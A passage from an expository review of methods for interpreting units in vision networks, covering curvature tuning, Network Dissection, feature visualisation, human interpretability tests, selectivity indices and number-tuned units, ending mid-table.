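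In Conv3 to Conv5, the photographs were more consistent with boundary detection, but the fitted parameters do not always match the photographs. Conv3-156 responds to the lower borders of light objects, so one would expect a preferred angle near the bottom and fairly narrow tuning around it. The fit has σa = 171°, the widest value on the grid, at which even an element on the opposite side of the shape would get more than half of the full response. Its σc is 0.01, the narrowest value on the grid, so the modeled response requires a curvature of almost exactly 0.5. The fit is wrong about angle and implausible about curvature despite a correlation of 0.67, so the parameters need as much scrutiny as the correlation.

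In the fully connected layers, the shapes were poor stimuli. Among the ten best-fitting units per layer, the best photograph drove the unit about twice as strongly as the best shape in Conv2 to Conv4, four to five times as strongly in FC6 and FC7, and more than eight times as strongly in FC8. Something other than the outline must produce the rest of the response, possibly colour, texture or background. White shapes cannot test the effect of colour, but Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, found colour-selective units in every convolutional layer of VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet, including one in Conv4 for red mushrooms. When they removed colour from test photographs, the top-5 error rose from 10.14% to 26.37%. Because any fixed set of stimuli covers a tiny fraction of possible images, Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring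 and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, proposed searching for each unit's best stimulus instead.

The same doubt applies to the neurons that served as the standard. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used neurons' responses to guide a program that synthesises images, and found that V4 neurons aligned more strongly with a program that emphasises texture than with one that emphasises whole objects. Outline curvature may therefore be only part of what V4 neurons respond to, and a unit that matches them on silhouettes might not match them on other images. Pospisil and colleagues compared units and neurons more directly by using single AlexNet units to predict V4 responses to the shapes. They fitted on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest, so that choosing among 22,096 units would not give AlexNet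 an unfair advantage over the five-parameter curvature model. The curvature model predicted 56 of the 109 neurons better and an AlexNet unit the other 53, with mostly small differences. For most neurons, the curvature model and the AlexNet unit explained largely the same part of the response, which is decent evidence of shared tuning, but only for these shapes.

Curvature tuning might also be a by-product of some other goal. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 networks trained for different purposes and found that features from networks trained to classify objects predicted V4 neurons best. It suggested that V4's selectivity for geometric properties can result from the goal of recognising things. AlexNet's last layer shows how this could work, because the training labels determine what each unit signals. Unit FC8-271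 has a curvature fit of 0.73 and a TI of 0.91, which makes it more V4-like on those two measures than the average V4 neuron. It signals red wolves, so its curvature tuning could come from learning to recognise their pointed ears and the dip between them.

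## Finding, labelling and synthesising the images a unit prefers

Pospisil and colleagues could test units with 362 white shapes because Pasupathy and Connor had already formed a hypothesis about what V4 neurons prefer. Nobody has such a hypothesis for most units in a trained network, so the experimenter must first find out what kind of image excites the unit. The simplest way is to search a large collection of photographs. The experimenter can also compare the unit's activity with pictures whose contents people have outlined and named, or use the network's gradients to compute an image from scratch.

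### Ranking photographs by activation

An experimenter runs thousands of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and looks at those with the highest activations. A convolutional channel produces a grid of values for each photograph, which must be reduced to a single score for ranking. Ranking by the largest value finds small objects and shows where to crop the photograph, while ranking by the average favours textures that fill the photograph. The method needs only one pass through the network per photograph and assumes nothing about the unit, so it is a sensible first step with almost any network.

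Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used rankings to study what a network learns when it is trained only on scene labels. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as bedroom and art gallery, with no labels for objects such as beds or paintings.

They first found which part of each top-ranked photograph affected the unit's activation. They covered one patch of 11 by 11 pixels at a time, moving the patch three pixels at a time across and down the image. This produced about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph, and they recorded how much the activation changed for each copy. Averaging the resulting maps over a unit's top photographs gave its effective receptive field. After the pooling that follows Conv5, this field was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's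 architecture would allow 195.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw the 60 image regions that excited each unit most. They named the common theme, marked the regions that did not fit it, and put the theme into one of six classes, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. In every layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of the regions.

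In the pooled Conv5 layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of a different type. A network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet had 15 units for dogs instead. Training seems to produce detectors for the objects that help with the task. The number of units for each object correlated more strongly with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a scene (0.84) than with how common it was in scene photographs (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also deleted objects from photographs one by one for as long as the network still named the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and the wall in only 28%.

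The other 115 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these may represent textures or parts, or may not have finished learning.

The main weakness of ranking is that it shows only the images that produce a unit's strongest responses. Zhou and colleagues ranked about 200,000 images, so the top 60 are 0.03% of the collection. Suppose a unit gives 100 for dogs' faces and 70 for car wheels. If the collection contains 60 good dogs' faces, no wheel will appear among the top 60, although the unit passes a value of 70 to the next layer whenever an image contains a wheel. The label "dog's face" would then fit all the top images but leave out the unit's response to wheels. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) raises the same concern about features that produce, say, 70%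 of the maximum response.

Top images can also make a unit look more consistent than it is. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a random mixture of units whose top image patches consistently showed heads, but which matched heads less well over the whole dataset. It therefore helps to look at photographs from the middle of the ranking too, such as those that produce about half of the maximum response. If these show the same thing as the top images, perhaps smaller or less clearly, the label is much more reliable.

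### Matching units to labelled concepts

Asking people to name themes is slow when a network has thousands of units, and different people use different words. An automatic method is better for counting types of unit or comparing networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard one. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts. Labels for objects, parts and materials apply to outlined regions, and labels for textures and scenes apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

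For each channel, the method works as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and collect the channel's activations at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. For each image, enlarge the channel's grid of activations (13 by 13 in Conv5) to the size of the labelled image by interpolation. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T, and call the marked region M.
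4. For each concept, take the labelled region L and compute the intersection over union, summed over images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

5. Give the channel the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in". The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept, so that images in which nobody outlined any objects do not lower a unit's score for "dog".

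Suppose, using invented pixel counts, that M covers 500,000 pixels, dogs cover 300,000, and the two overlap in 100,000. The union is 500,000 + 300,000 − 100,000 = 700,000 pixels, so the IoU is 100,000/700,000 ≈ 0.14 and the unit counts as a dog detector.

Now suppose the overlap is only 31,000 pixels. The IoU is 31,000/769,000 = 0.0403, which still passes. But 94% of the region where this unit is strongly active contains no dog, and the unit misses 90% of the dog pixels, so few people would call it a dog detector.

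The cut-off is less arbitrary than this example suggests. If M covers 0.5% of the pixels and an unrelated concept covers 2%, the expected IoU is only about 0.004. A 13 by 13 grid also cannot trace an outline closely, so even a very good detector will score well below 1. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. So the cut-off is acceptable for comparing networks, but a claim about a single unit should always include its score.

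The score also depends on how much of the images a concept covers, which has nothing to do with the unit. If M covers 0.5% of the pixels and "sky" covers 15%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/15 = 0.033, even if the unit is active only in the sky. For the same M, a concept that covers 0.01% of the pixels cannot score above 0.02. A unit with a clear preference for something very large or very small can therefore end up without a label.

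The fixed vocabulary causes a different kind of error, because a unit that responds to something Broden has no label for gets either no label or the nearest available one. In the scene-trained AlexNet, people described one Conv4 unit as detecting horizontal lines and another as detecting windows, while the algorithm chose "crosswalk" and "chequered". The method also keeps only the best label, which is a problem for units like one in GoogLeNet that responded to both horses and dogs.

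Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing raters 15 image patches for each unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people, and the raters did not know which. The table gives the results for the scene-trained AlexNet. It covers only units for which an earlier group of raters had accepted a human-written description, and omits the less common types of unit (materials, parts and scenes).

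| Layer | Units describable / all | Colour | Texture | Object | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 57 / 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| Conv2 | 126 / 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| Conv3 | 247 / 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| Conv4 | 258 / 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| Conv5 | 194 / 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colour units make up 63% of the describable units in Conv1 and 6% in Conv5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. Network Dissection's automatic labels are worst in the early layers. For textures they remain poor even in Conv5, where raters accepted 39% of them and 96% of the human labels. An automatic label is thus a reasonable first guess for an object detector in a late layer, but less reliable for a texture unit.

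The training task strongly affects which detectors appear. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that had at least one detector in each network's last convolutional layer. Training on scenes produced detectors for more concepts than training on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks that learned from unlabelled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later found many object detectors in a network trained to write captions.

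Deeper architectures scored higher by the same count, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. But their last layers contain different numbers of units, and more units mean more chances to match a concept. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first. Tripling the width of Conv5 in an AlexNet-like network also increased the number of distinct detectors, although widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

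Units can change their labels when training continues on a new task. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in Conv5 kept their concept and 117 changed. One that had detected white dogs became a detector of waterfalls. Of the units that changed, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. Such units may have been responding to the simpler property all along, and "white dog" may have been only the best available name for it. A label does not show whether the network uses the unit, but deletion experiments can test this.

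### Describing units in words

Later methods avoid the fixed list of concepts by writing a description for each unit. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that the first such methods still learned from human annotations. More recent ones automate the process with models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text. A written description can be as specific as "white fur against a dark background", which a list of single nouns doesn't allow. But it can also sound convincing and be wrong, so researchers need to test it on new images.

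Lad and colleagues built such a test for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 of macaque monkeys. They used a "digital twin", a network trained on earlier recordings to predict each neuron's responses. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and picked the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest for each neuron. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles images and text, wrote a detailed caption for each of these photographs, then condensed the captions into a short hypothesis about what excites and what suppresses the neuron. An image generator drew new pictures from the hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's responses to them.

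The new pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images for 96.1% of the V4 neurons, while random photographs did so for about 10% of neurons. Pictures of what should suppress the neuron brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of V4 neurons, but for only 56% of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that what suppresses a V1 neuron may be hard to put into words.

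These are impressive numbers, but every response in the loop is a prediction by the twin, so any error the twin makes about a neuron will carry over into both the description and its test. The 95th percentile is also a fairly easy target for a description derived from the top 15 of 1.2 million images, because 60,000 of those images exceed it. Lad and colleagues also shifted, resized and rotated each new picture to suit the neuron. A description of a V1 neuron could therefore pass without giving the right orientation, which is a large part of what such a neuron is tuned to.

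The test also shows only that pictures fitting the description excite the neuron, so a neuron that also responds to something quite different would still pass. Experimenters can run the same loop on a network unit without a twin, because they can show the unit itself as many newly generated pictures as they like.

### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Photographs have the drawback that features occur together. A dog's eye nearly always appears in a dog's face, so the top photographs may not show which of the two excites the unit. The promise of feature visualisation is that a computed image will contain only what the unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009. It starts from an image x, usually random noise, and looks for the image that maximises

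a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images (a regulariser), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step the program computes how the whole expression would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases it.

The toy edge filter from the start, with weights −1, 0 and +1, shows how this works. The gradient of its weighted sum is the list of weights. From an even grey of 100, 100 and 100, a step of size 5 gives 95, 100 and 105, and raises the unit's value from 0 to 10. The steps continue until the first pixel is black and the third is white. The middle pixel stays grey because its weight is 0, so its final value comes from the starting image and is unrelated to what the unit prefers. If the starting image is the reversed edge (200, 10 and 10), rectification holds both the output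 and its gradient at zero, so the image never changes. It is therefore safer to maximise the value before rectification.

For a unit in a deep layer, the gradient changes at every step. Without a regulariser, the result usually looks like noise, because many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a very strong response without forming anything a person would recognise. One remedy is to shift and rotate the image slightly at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive these movements can grow. Another is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. A newer method, MACO, keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for natural photographs and changes only where the patterns fall. To find out whether a unit responds to several things, one can compute several images at once and reward differences between them.

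Each of these settings affects the image. A dog's face that appears only under a strong regulariser may reflect the regulariser as much as the unit. The settings also do not transfer easily between networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers had tuned most of them for GoogLeNet alone. To compare several networks, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore stopped optimising each image once it produced a set level of activation, instead of after a fixed number of steps.

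Physiologists cannot compute gradients for a real neuron, but they can use its responses to guide a search. Tsai and Cox designed their method to work for both real neurons and network units. Their program presents a batch of random variations on the current image, measures the responses, and moves towards the variations that produced the strongest ones. It keeps the overall contrast fixed, because otherwise the search would mostly just increase the contrast. It also repeats the search from different starting images, since neither this method nor gradient ascent is guaranteed to find the image that produces the strongest possible response.

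This method requires many presentations. Tsai and Cox allowed up to 100 per pixel value, which for a colour image of AlexNet's input size would be about 15 million. At five images a second, that is 36 days of continuous recording. Experimenters who work with real neurons therefore use the neuron's responses to steer an image generator with far fewer adjustable numbers, as Wang and Ponce did in V4. The generator then serves as the regulariser and has a similar influence on the outcome.

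Tsai and Cox also explored how the response changes around the best image, which that image alone cannot show. At a fixed distance from it, their program looks for one image that keeps the response as high as possible and another that lowers it as much as possible. For a unit tuned to stripes at 45°, the first search slides the stripes sideways and the second turns them. The result is close to a tuning curve, but nobody has to choose the stimulus property in advance.

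### Testing whether people can predict a unit's responses

Appealing pictures are not evidence that anyone understands the unit. Borowski and colleagues proposed a test based on the idea that someone who understands what a unit prefers should be able to tell which of two new photographs excites it more. They used channels from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also known as InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that strongly suppressed it. These were either synthesised images or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's responses, excited it more.

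With synthesised images, the ten participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the inventors of the visualisation method had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones, so the published examples were probably not misleading in that respect.

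Testing with photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations, but Borowski and colleagues argue convincingly that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. The test was deliberately easy, though, because the two choices came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a 90 by 90 pixel square in grey-brown or a similar average colour. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more. Synthesised images should have an advantage in this task if they isolate the feature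 that matters. Each of five groups of 50 participants saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except at the key place, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised images | 66–67% |

Without any reference images, people did better than chance, presumably because covering the main object usually lowers the unit's response. A rule that always chose the copy with the main object visible scored 63%. The reference images therefore added little, and synthesised images helped no more than the other kinds. Two of the experimenters took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

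The gap between 92% in the first study and 67% in this one shows that it is much easier to know what kind of photograph excites a channel than which part of the photograph does so. The test is limited because a square of fixed size covers the crucial feature only roughly, and because the two copies gave similar activations in some trials. People did better when the difference in activation was larger.

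The 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the easier test on nine networks, including two transformers, and collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every network. People scored lower on the newest architectures, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Training a network to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input made the synthesised images more helpful, but photographs were still far better. Scores fell sharply when the two choices produced less extreme activations, so 80% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding.

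*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on what those scores measure. In a control experiment, it replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit's preference. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could use the suppressing images to rule out the wrong answer without knowing what the unit preferred. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and this transformer 80%, but when the scores are measured from these new baselines, the transformer comes out ahead.

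This weakens comparisons between networks more than it weakens the finding about photographs. Borowski and colleagues had also run versions of their test without suppressing images, where this shortcut is not available, and people still did better with photographs. When the only reference was a single exciting image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthesised image.

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words. This part of the study covers only vision transformers and tests features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, so its rankings do not apply to convolutional networks. Even so, confidence in a label is poor evidence that it is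 right, because participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, a transformer that came last of the six models on the clicking task.

Several groups have tried to improve the synthesised images. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method that aligns the internal activations of the synthesised image with those of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, its images were easier to describe than those of competing methods. People also matched them better to photographs that excite the same unit, but a method designed to imitate photographs has an advantage in that task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of MACO with 174 people, based on the occlusion task. The choice of visualisation method significantly affected how often participants answered correctly. The test provides little evidence about the middle layers, because it used units from the output layer, where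 each unit already has a category name.

### When the synthesised image misrepresents the unit

A more basic objection is that feature visualisation is not guaranteed to be reliable, even if people find the pictures perfectly clear. Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued this in 2023, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel note. Geirhos and colleagues built networks that behave normally on photographs but whose feature visualisations show whatever image the researchers chose.

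This is possible because a synthesised image is unlike any photograph, especially early in gradient ascent. Suppose we add a second input to the toy edge detector that gives 0 for all natural images but 1,000 for a particular checkerboard. The unit still detects edges in photographs, but gradient ascent can find the checkerboard, because it produces the highest activation, and the resulting image will show nothing about edges.

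Ordinary networks are not deliberately altered in this way, so this result matters most when someone has a motive to hide what a network does. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered network and found that it processed synthesised images very differently from photographs. They proved that, without strong assumptions about the function a network computes, the function's maxima do not determine how it behaves elsewhere.

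The human tests partly counter this objection, since people could not have scored 82% with synthesised images that were unrelated to the responses to photographs. Also, a proof about all possible networks might not describe the ones that training produces. But the objection still applies to any single image, because nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is misleading.

Synthesised images also seem to exaggerate what a unit prefers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts human brain activity from the activations of a transformer. For a brain area that specialises in faces, their images produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a photograph of a face did. A response that strong may depend on features that faces never have. It is therefore worth measuring the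 unit's response to photographs that contain whatever the synthesised image seems to show. If the image is full of spirals but photographs of spirals do not activate the unit, it should not be labelled a "spiral detector".

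## Checking that a selective unit is what it seems

Calling a unit a "face detector" implies that it responds to most faces and to little else. Top-ranked photographs and synthesised images can't establish this, because they mainly show what activates the unit most. To test the claim, experimenters usually present labelled sets of images, average the unit's responses to each set, and calculate a selectivity index or run a significance test. Both the index and the test can make an ordinary unit look like a detector.

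The choice of test images limits what an experimenter can learn about a unit. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, trained a fully connected network (not a convolutional one) to sort small pictures into ten classes, and then studied its output unit for trucks as if they did not know its job. The unit responded most to trucks when the test included all ten classes, but when trucks were left out it appeared to be selective for cars, which explained 30% of the variance in its responses. In a second simulation, they added one logo to the cat pictures and another to the dog pictures. A network trained on these pictures told cats from dogs 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the original network. Its cat and dog units responded mainly to the logos, but an experimenter who had not noticed the logos would have reported that the units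 were selective for cats and dogs.

### High selectivity with many false alarms

The usual class selectivity index is

S = (μ_best − μ_others) / (μ_best + μ_others)

where μ_best is the unit's mean response to the class that excites it most and μ_others is its mean response to all the other images. For responses that are never negative, S is 0 if the two means are equal and 1 if the unit is silent for every other class. An index of 0.5 means that the best class gets three times the response of the others, and 0.9 means 19 times.

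Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give the numbers for a unit in VGG-16, a convolutional network, which Network Dissection had labelled a bus detector. They showed it 100,000 photographs, 300 of them of buses. Its mean response was 131.9 for buses and 16.1 for everything else, so

S = (131.9 − 16.1) / (131.9 + 16.1) = 115.8 / 148.0 = 0.78

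Of the 100 photographs that most excited the unit, only 45 showed buses, despite its apparently strong selectivity. The unit was also active to some degree for 64% of the other photographs, or about 63,700 images. A GoogLeNet unit with the same label had an index of 0.52 for buses, but none of the 100 photographs that most excited it showed one.

A unit can have an even higher index and still produce far more false alarms than hits, because any one class is a small share of the images. Suppose a unit outputs either 100 or 0, and is tested on 1,000 images from each of 1,000 classes, one of which is faces. If it is active for 90% of the faces and 1% of everything else, its means are 90 and 1, so S = 89/91 = 0.98. But 1% of the 999,000 other images is 9,990 false alarms, compared with 900 hits, so when the unit is active there is a 92% chance that the image is not a face.

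Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity on 5,210 units from AlexNet's Conv5, FC6 and FC7 layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One of the most selective units by the usual measures was FC6-1199, which responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies.

| Measure | How to calculate it | FC6-1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | S, as above | 0.92 |
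| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Hit rate at that cut-off | Share of all Monarch butterflies that are among those 60 images | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus the share of other images that pass, at the best possible cut-off | 0.82 |

The precision of 0.98 means that 59 of the top 60 images were Monarch butterflies. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the cut-off to catch most of them also lets in other images. At the cut-off with the best informedness, at most about 12% of the 720,000 other images pass, which is as many as 86,000 images. Gale and colleagues describe this as a false-alarm rate of over 99%, meaning the share of images above the cut-off that are not Monarch butterflies. Signal-detection studies usually use the term for the share of non-Monarch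 images that pass, so it's important to check which one a paper reports.

The index is so high partly because most images do not activate the unit at all, which brings μ_others close to zero. In FC7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best class. Unit FC7-0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans. A unit that responds to a single image scores the maximum of 1 for that image's class. The index can also be far too low. If a unit's activation is 100 for every face and 90 for everything else, S is only 0.05, although a cut-off at 95 would separate the faces perfectly.

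None of the 5,210 units completely separated any class from the others. For the best unit, 8% of the images in its class ranked above every image from other classes. Synthesised images gave little more support for object detectors. At least 80% of participants saw a common object in the images for 4.3% of Conv5 units and 3.1% of FC6 units, compared with 59.3% of output units. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

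That conclusion depends on what counts as an object. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for breeds of dog, so a perfect dog detector would look like a poor detector of any one breed. The bus test partly avoids this problem because it treated three ImageNet classes as one, but even then no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a matter of terminology. A histogram of the unit's responses to the class and to everything else is more informative than any of these indices, and anyone who claims that a unit is a detector should report its hit rate and number of false alarms at a stated cut-off.

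### How many units pass by chance

Testing thousands of units also produces false positives. In a test at the 1% level, about one in a hundred units with no real preference will pass. AlexNet's Conv5 has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units, so about 433 would pass even if none were selective. Finding 433 "number-selective" units in Conv5 would therefore not be evidence that any of them is selective for number. A network unit's response to a given image has no noise, so the chance variation comes from which images were sampled.

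If the units were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 21 and would rarely be far from 433. But Conv5 contains 169 copies of each of 256 filters, and copies of the same filter tend to pass or fail together, so the count can vary much more. A safer way to find the range expected by chance is to shuffle the image labels many times and repeat the whole analysis after each shuffle. Each repeat should use the same shuffled labels for every unit, so that the copies stay correlated.

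A simple defence is to select units on one set of images and test them again on another. Of the 433 chance units, only about four would pass a second 1% test, while most strongly tuned units would. Held-out images are also necessary for drawing tuning curves. If an experimenter defines a unit's preferred number as the one with the highest average response and then plots those same averages, the curve will peak at the preferred number even if the responses are random.

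The experimenter can also make the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For Conv5, the threshold becomes 0.01/43,264, or about 0.0000002. This keeps the chance of even one false pass below 1%, but it discards many units with weak but real tuning. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient, because it limits only the expected share of false passes among the units that pass.

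A third option is to keep only the highest score across all units from each shuffle, much as Mohan and colleagues did across stripe spacings. A unit's real score must then exceed nearly all of these maxima. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, using hospital records. Fewer than 1% of TabPFN's units were significantly linked to specific medical concepts.

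### Number-tuned units

Number is harder to test for than "bus" or "butterfly", because changing the number of objects in a picture always changes something else. Monkeys and crows have neurons that respond most to a particular number of items, even if nobody has trained the animals to count. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a convolutional network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs.

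The test images were dot patterns with 16 different numbers of items, from 1 to 30, in three sets. In the standard set, all dots had a radius of about 7 pixels. The first control set kept the total area of the dots at 1,200 pixels and their average spacing roughly constant. The second used varied shapes and, for numbers above four, kept the outer boundary of the group the same. Each combination of number and set had seven images, for a total of 336.

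Nasr and colleagues then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer. This test splits the variation in a unit's responses into a part that goes with number, a part that goes with the stimulus set, and an interaction, which is large if the unit's number tuning differs between sets. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the stimulus set nor the interaction did.

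By this rule, 3,601 units (9.6%) passed. Their average responses peaked at a preferred number and fell off on both sides, and the curves were wider for larger numbers, as they are in monkey neurons. About 78% of the units preferred six items or fewer. Nasr and colleagues also trained a small network to judge from these units' responses whether two images contained the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test with an equal number of unselected units would have shown whether the selected ones were more useful for this task.

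The control sets are sensible, but they can't hold every visual property constant. If the total dot area stays at 1,200 pixels, a single dot is about 39 pixels wide and each of thirty dots is about 7 pixels wide, so dot size falls as number rises. The total length of the dots' outlines rises with number in both the standard set (from about 44 to 1,320 pixels) and the first control set (from about 123 to 670). A unit that responds to the amount of edge would therefore respond more to larger numbers in both sets. The interaction test should exclude such a unit if its curves differ enough between sets, but seven images per combination may be too few to detect the difference.

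Units that prefer 1 or 30 are most open to this objection, and they make up 35% of the total. Nasr and colleagues checked for units whose response simply rises or falls with number and found that these were only 0.5% of the layer. But they counted only units whose tuning fitted a straight line reasonably well, so they could have missed units whose response drops steeply after one dot and then levels off.

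In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test with more images. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% with seven images per combination to about 2% with twenty and zero with eighty. They concluded that the original result came from having far fewer images than units.

Their data are important, but this explanation does not fit them. The expected percentage of false passes does not depend on the number of units. If no unit had a preference for number, about 1% would pass whether the test used seven images or eighty. Chance alone would therefore produce about 376 units, far fewer than 3,601, and the percentage passing would not fall to zero as the number of images grew.

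The requirement that the stimulus set have no significant effect is a more likely cause. With seven images per combination, each set contains 112 images, and two sets must differ by roughly 0.34 standard deviations for a test at the 1% level to detect the difference. With eighty images per combination, a difference of 0.10 is enough, so small effects that the first test missed now disqualify the unit. If the experimenter corrected for multiple tests by applying a stricter threshold to all three effects, the test would miss more effects of the stimulus set, and even more units would appear to be unaffected by it.

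The result with eighty images shows that every unit in the layer was affected at least slightly by area, density or shape, not that the units carry no information about number. If number explained 60% of a unit's variance and the stimulus set explained 1%, the unit would fail the test with enough images, although most people would call it number-tuned. Reporting how much variance each factor explains would be much more useful than counting the units that pass. One could also check whether each unit's preferred number in the standard set stays the same in the control sets.

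Zhang and Wu also trained a network with the same architecture to name the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. The units in the object-trained network are clearly less independent of size and density than these. But even the number-trained network had not learned an abstract idea of number. When the dots varied 50% more in size than they had during training, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, and most of the errors were on larger numbers.

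Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, tested the original architecture with 600 images of zero to four dots, 40 for each combination of number and stimulus set, and found that 10.47% of units were selective. This result does not directly answer Zhang and Wu, because the two tests differ in important ways. Nasr and Nieder added random noise to the convolutional units, because a blank image would otherwise give the same response every time. The noise makes small differences between stimulus sets harder to detect, so more units can pass the test. The blank images are also the same in all three sets, and a unit that merely distinguishes "something" from "nothing" will show a strong effect of number.

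### Number units without training

If a network with untrained, random weights contains just as many selective units as the trained one, training on photographs cannot explain them. Pospisil and colleagues used this control for curvature tuning, and studies of number-selective units show why it is important.

In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. They then showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots in three stimulus sets and found number-tuned units. The group's full study, published in 2021 with Gwangsu Kim as first author, examined the units in Conv5. KAIST, the group's institute, presents the result as evidence that innate cognitive functions can emerge from a network's layered wiring without any learning.

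Rearranging the weights destroys the filters, but each layer still has the same set of weight values that training produced. Drawing new weights at random removes these values too. Zhang and Wu did this with the architecture from the 2019 study, as did Nasr and Nieder, and both teams found more selective units in the untrained network than in the trained one.

| Study | Training | Numbers shown | Images per combination | Selective units |
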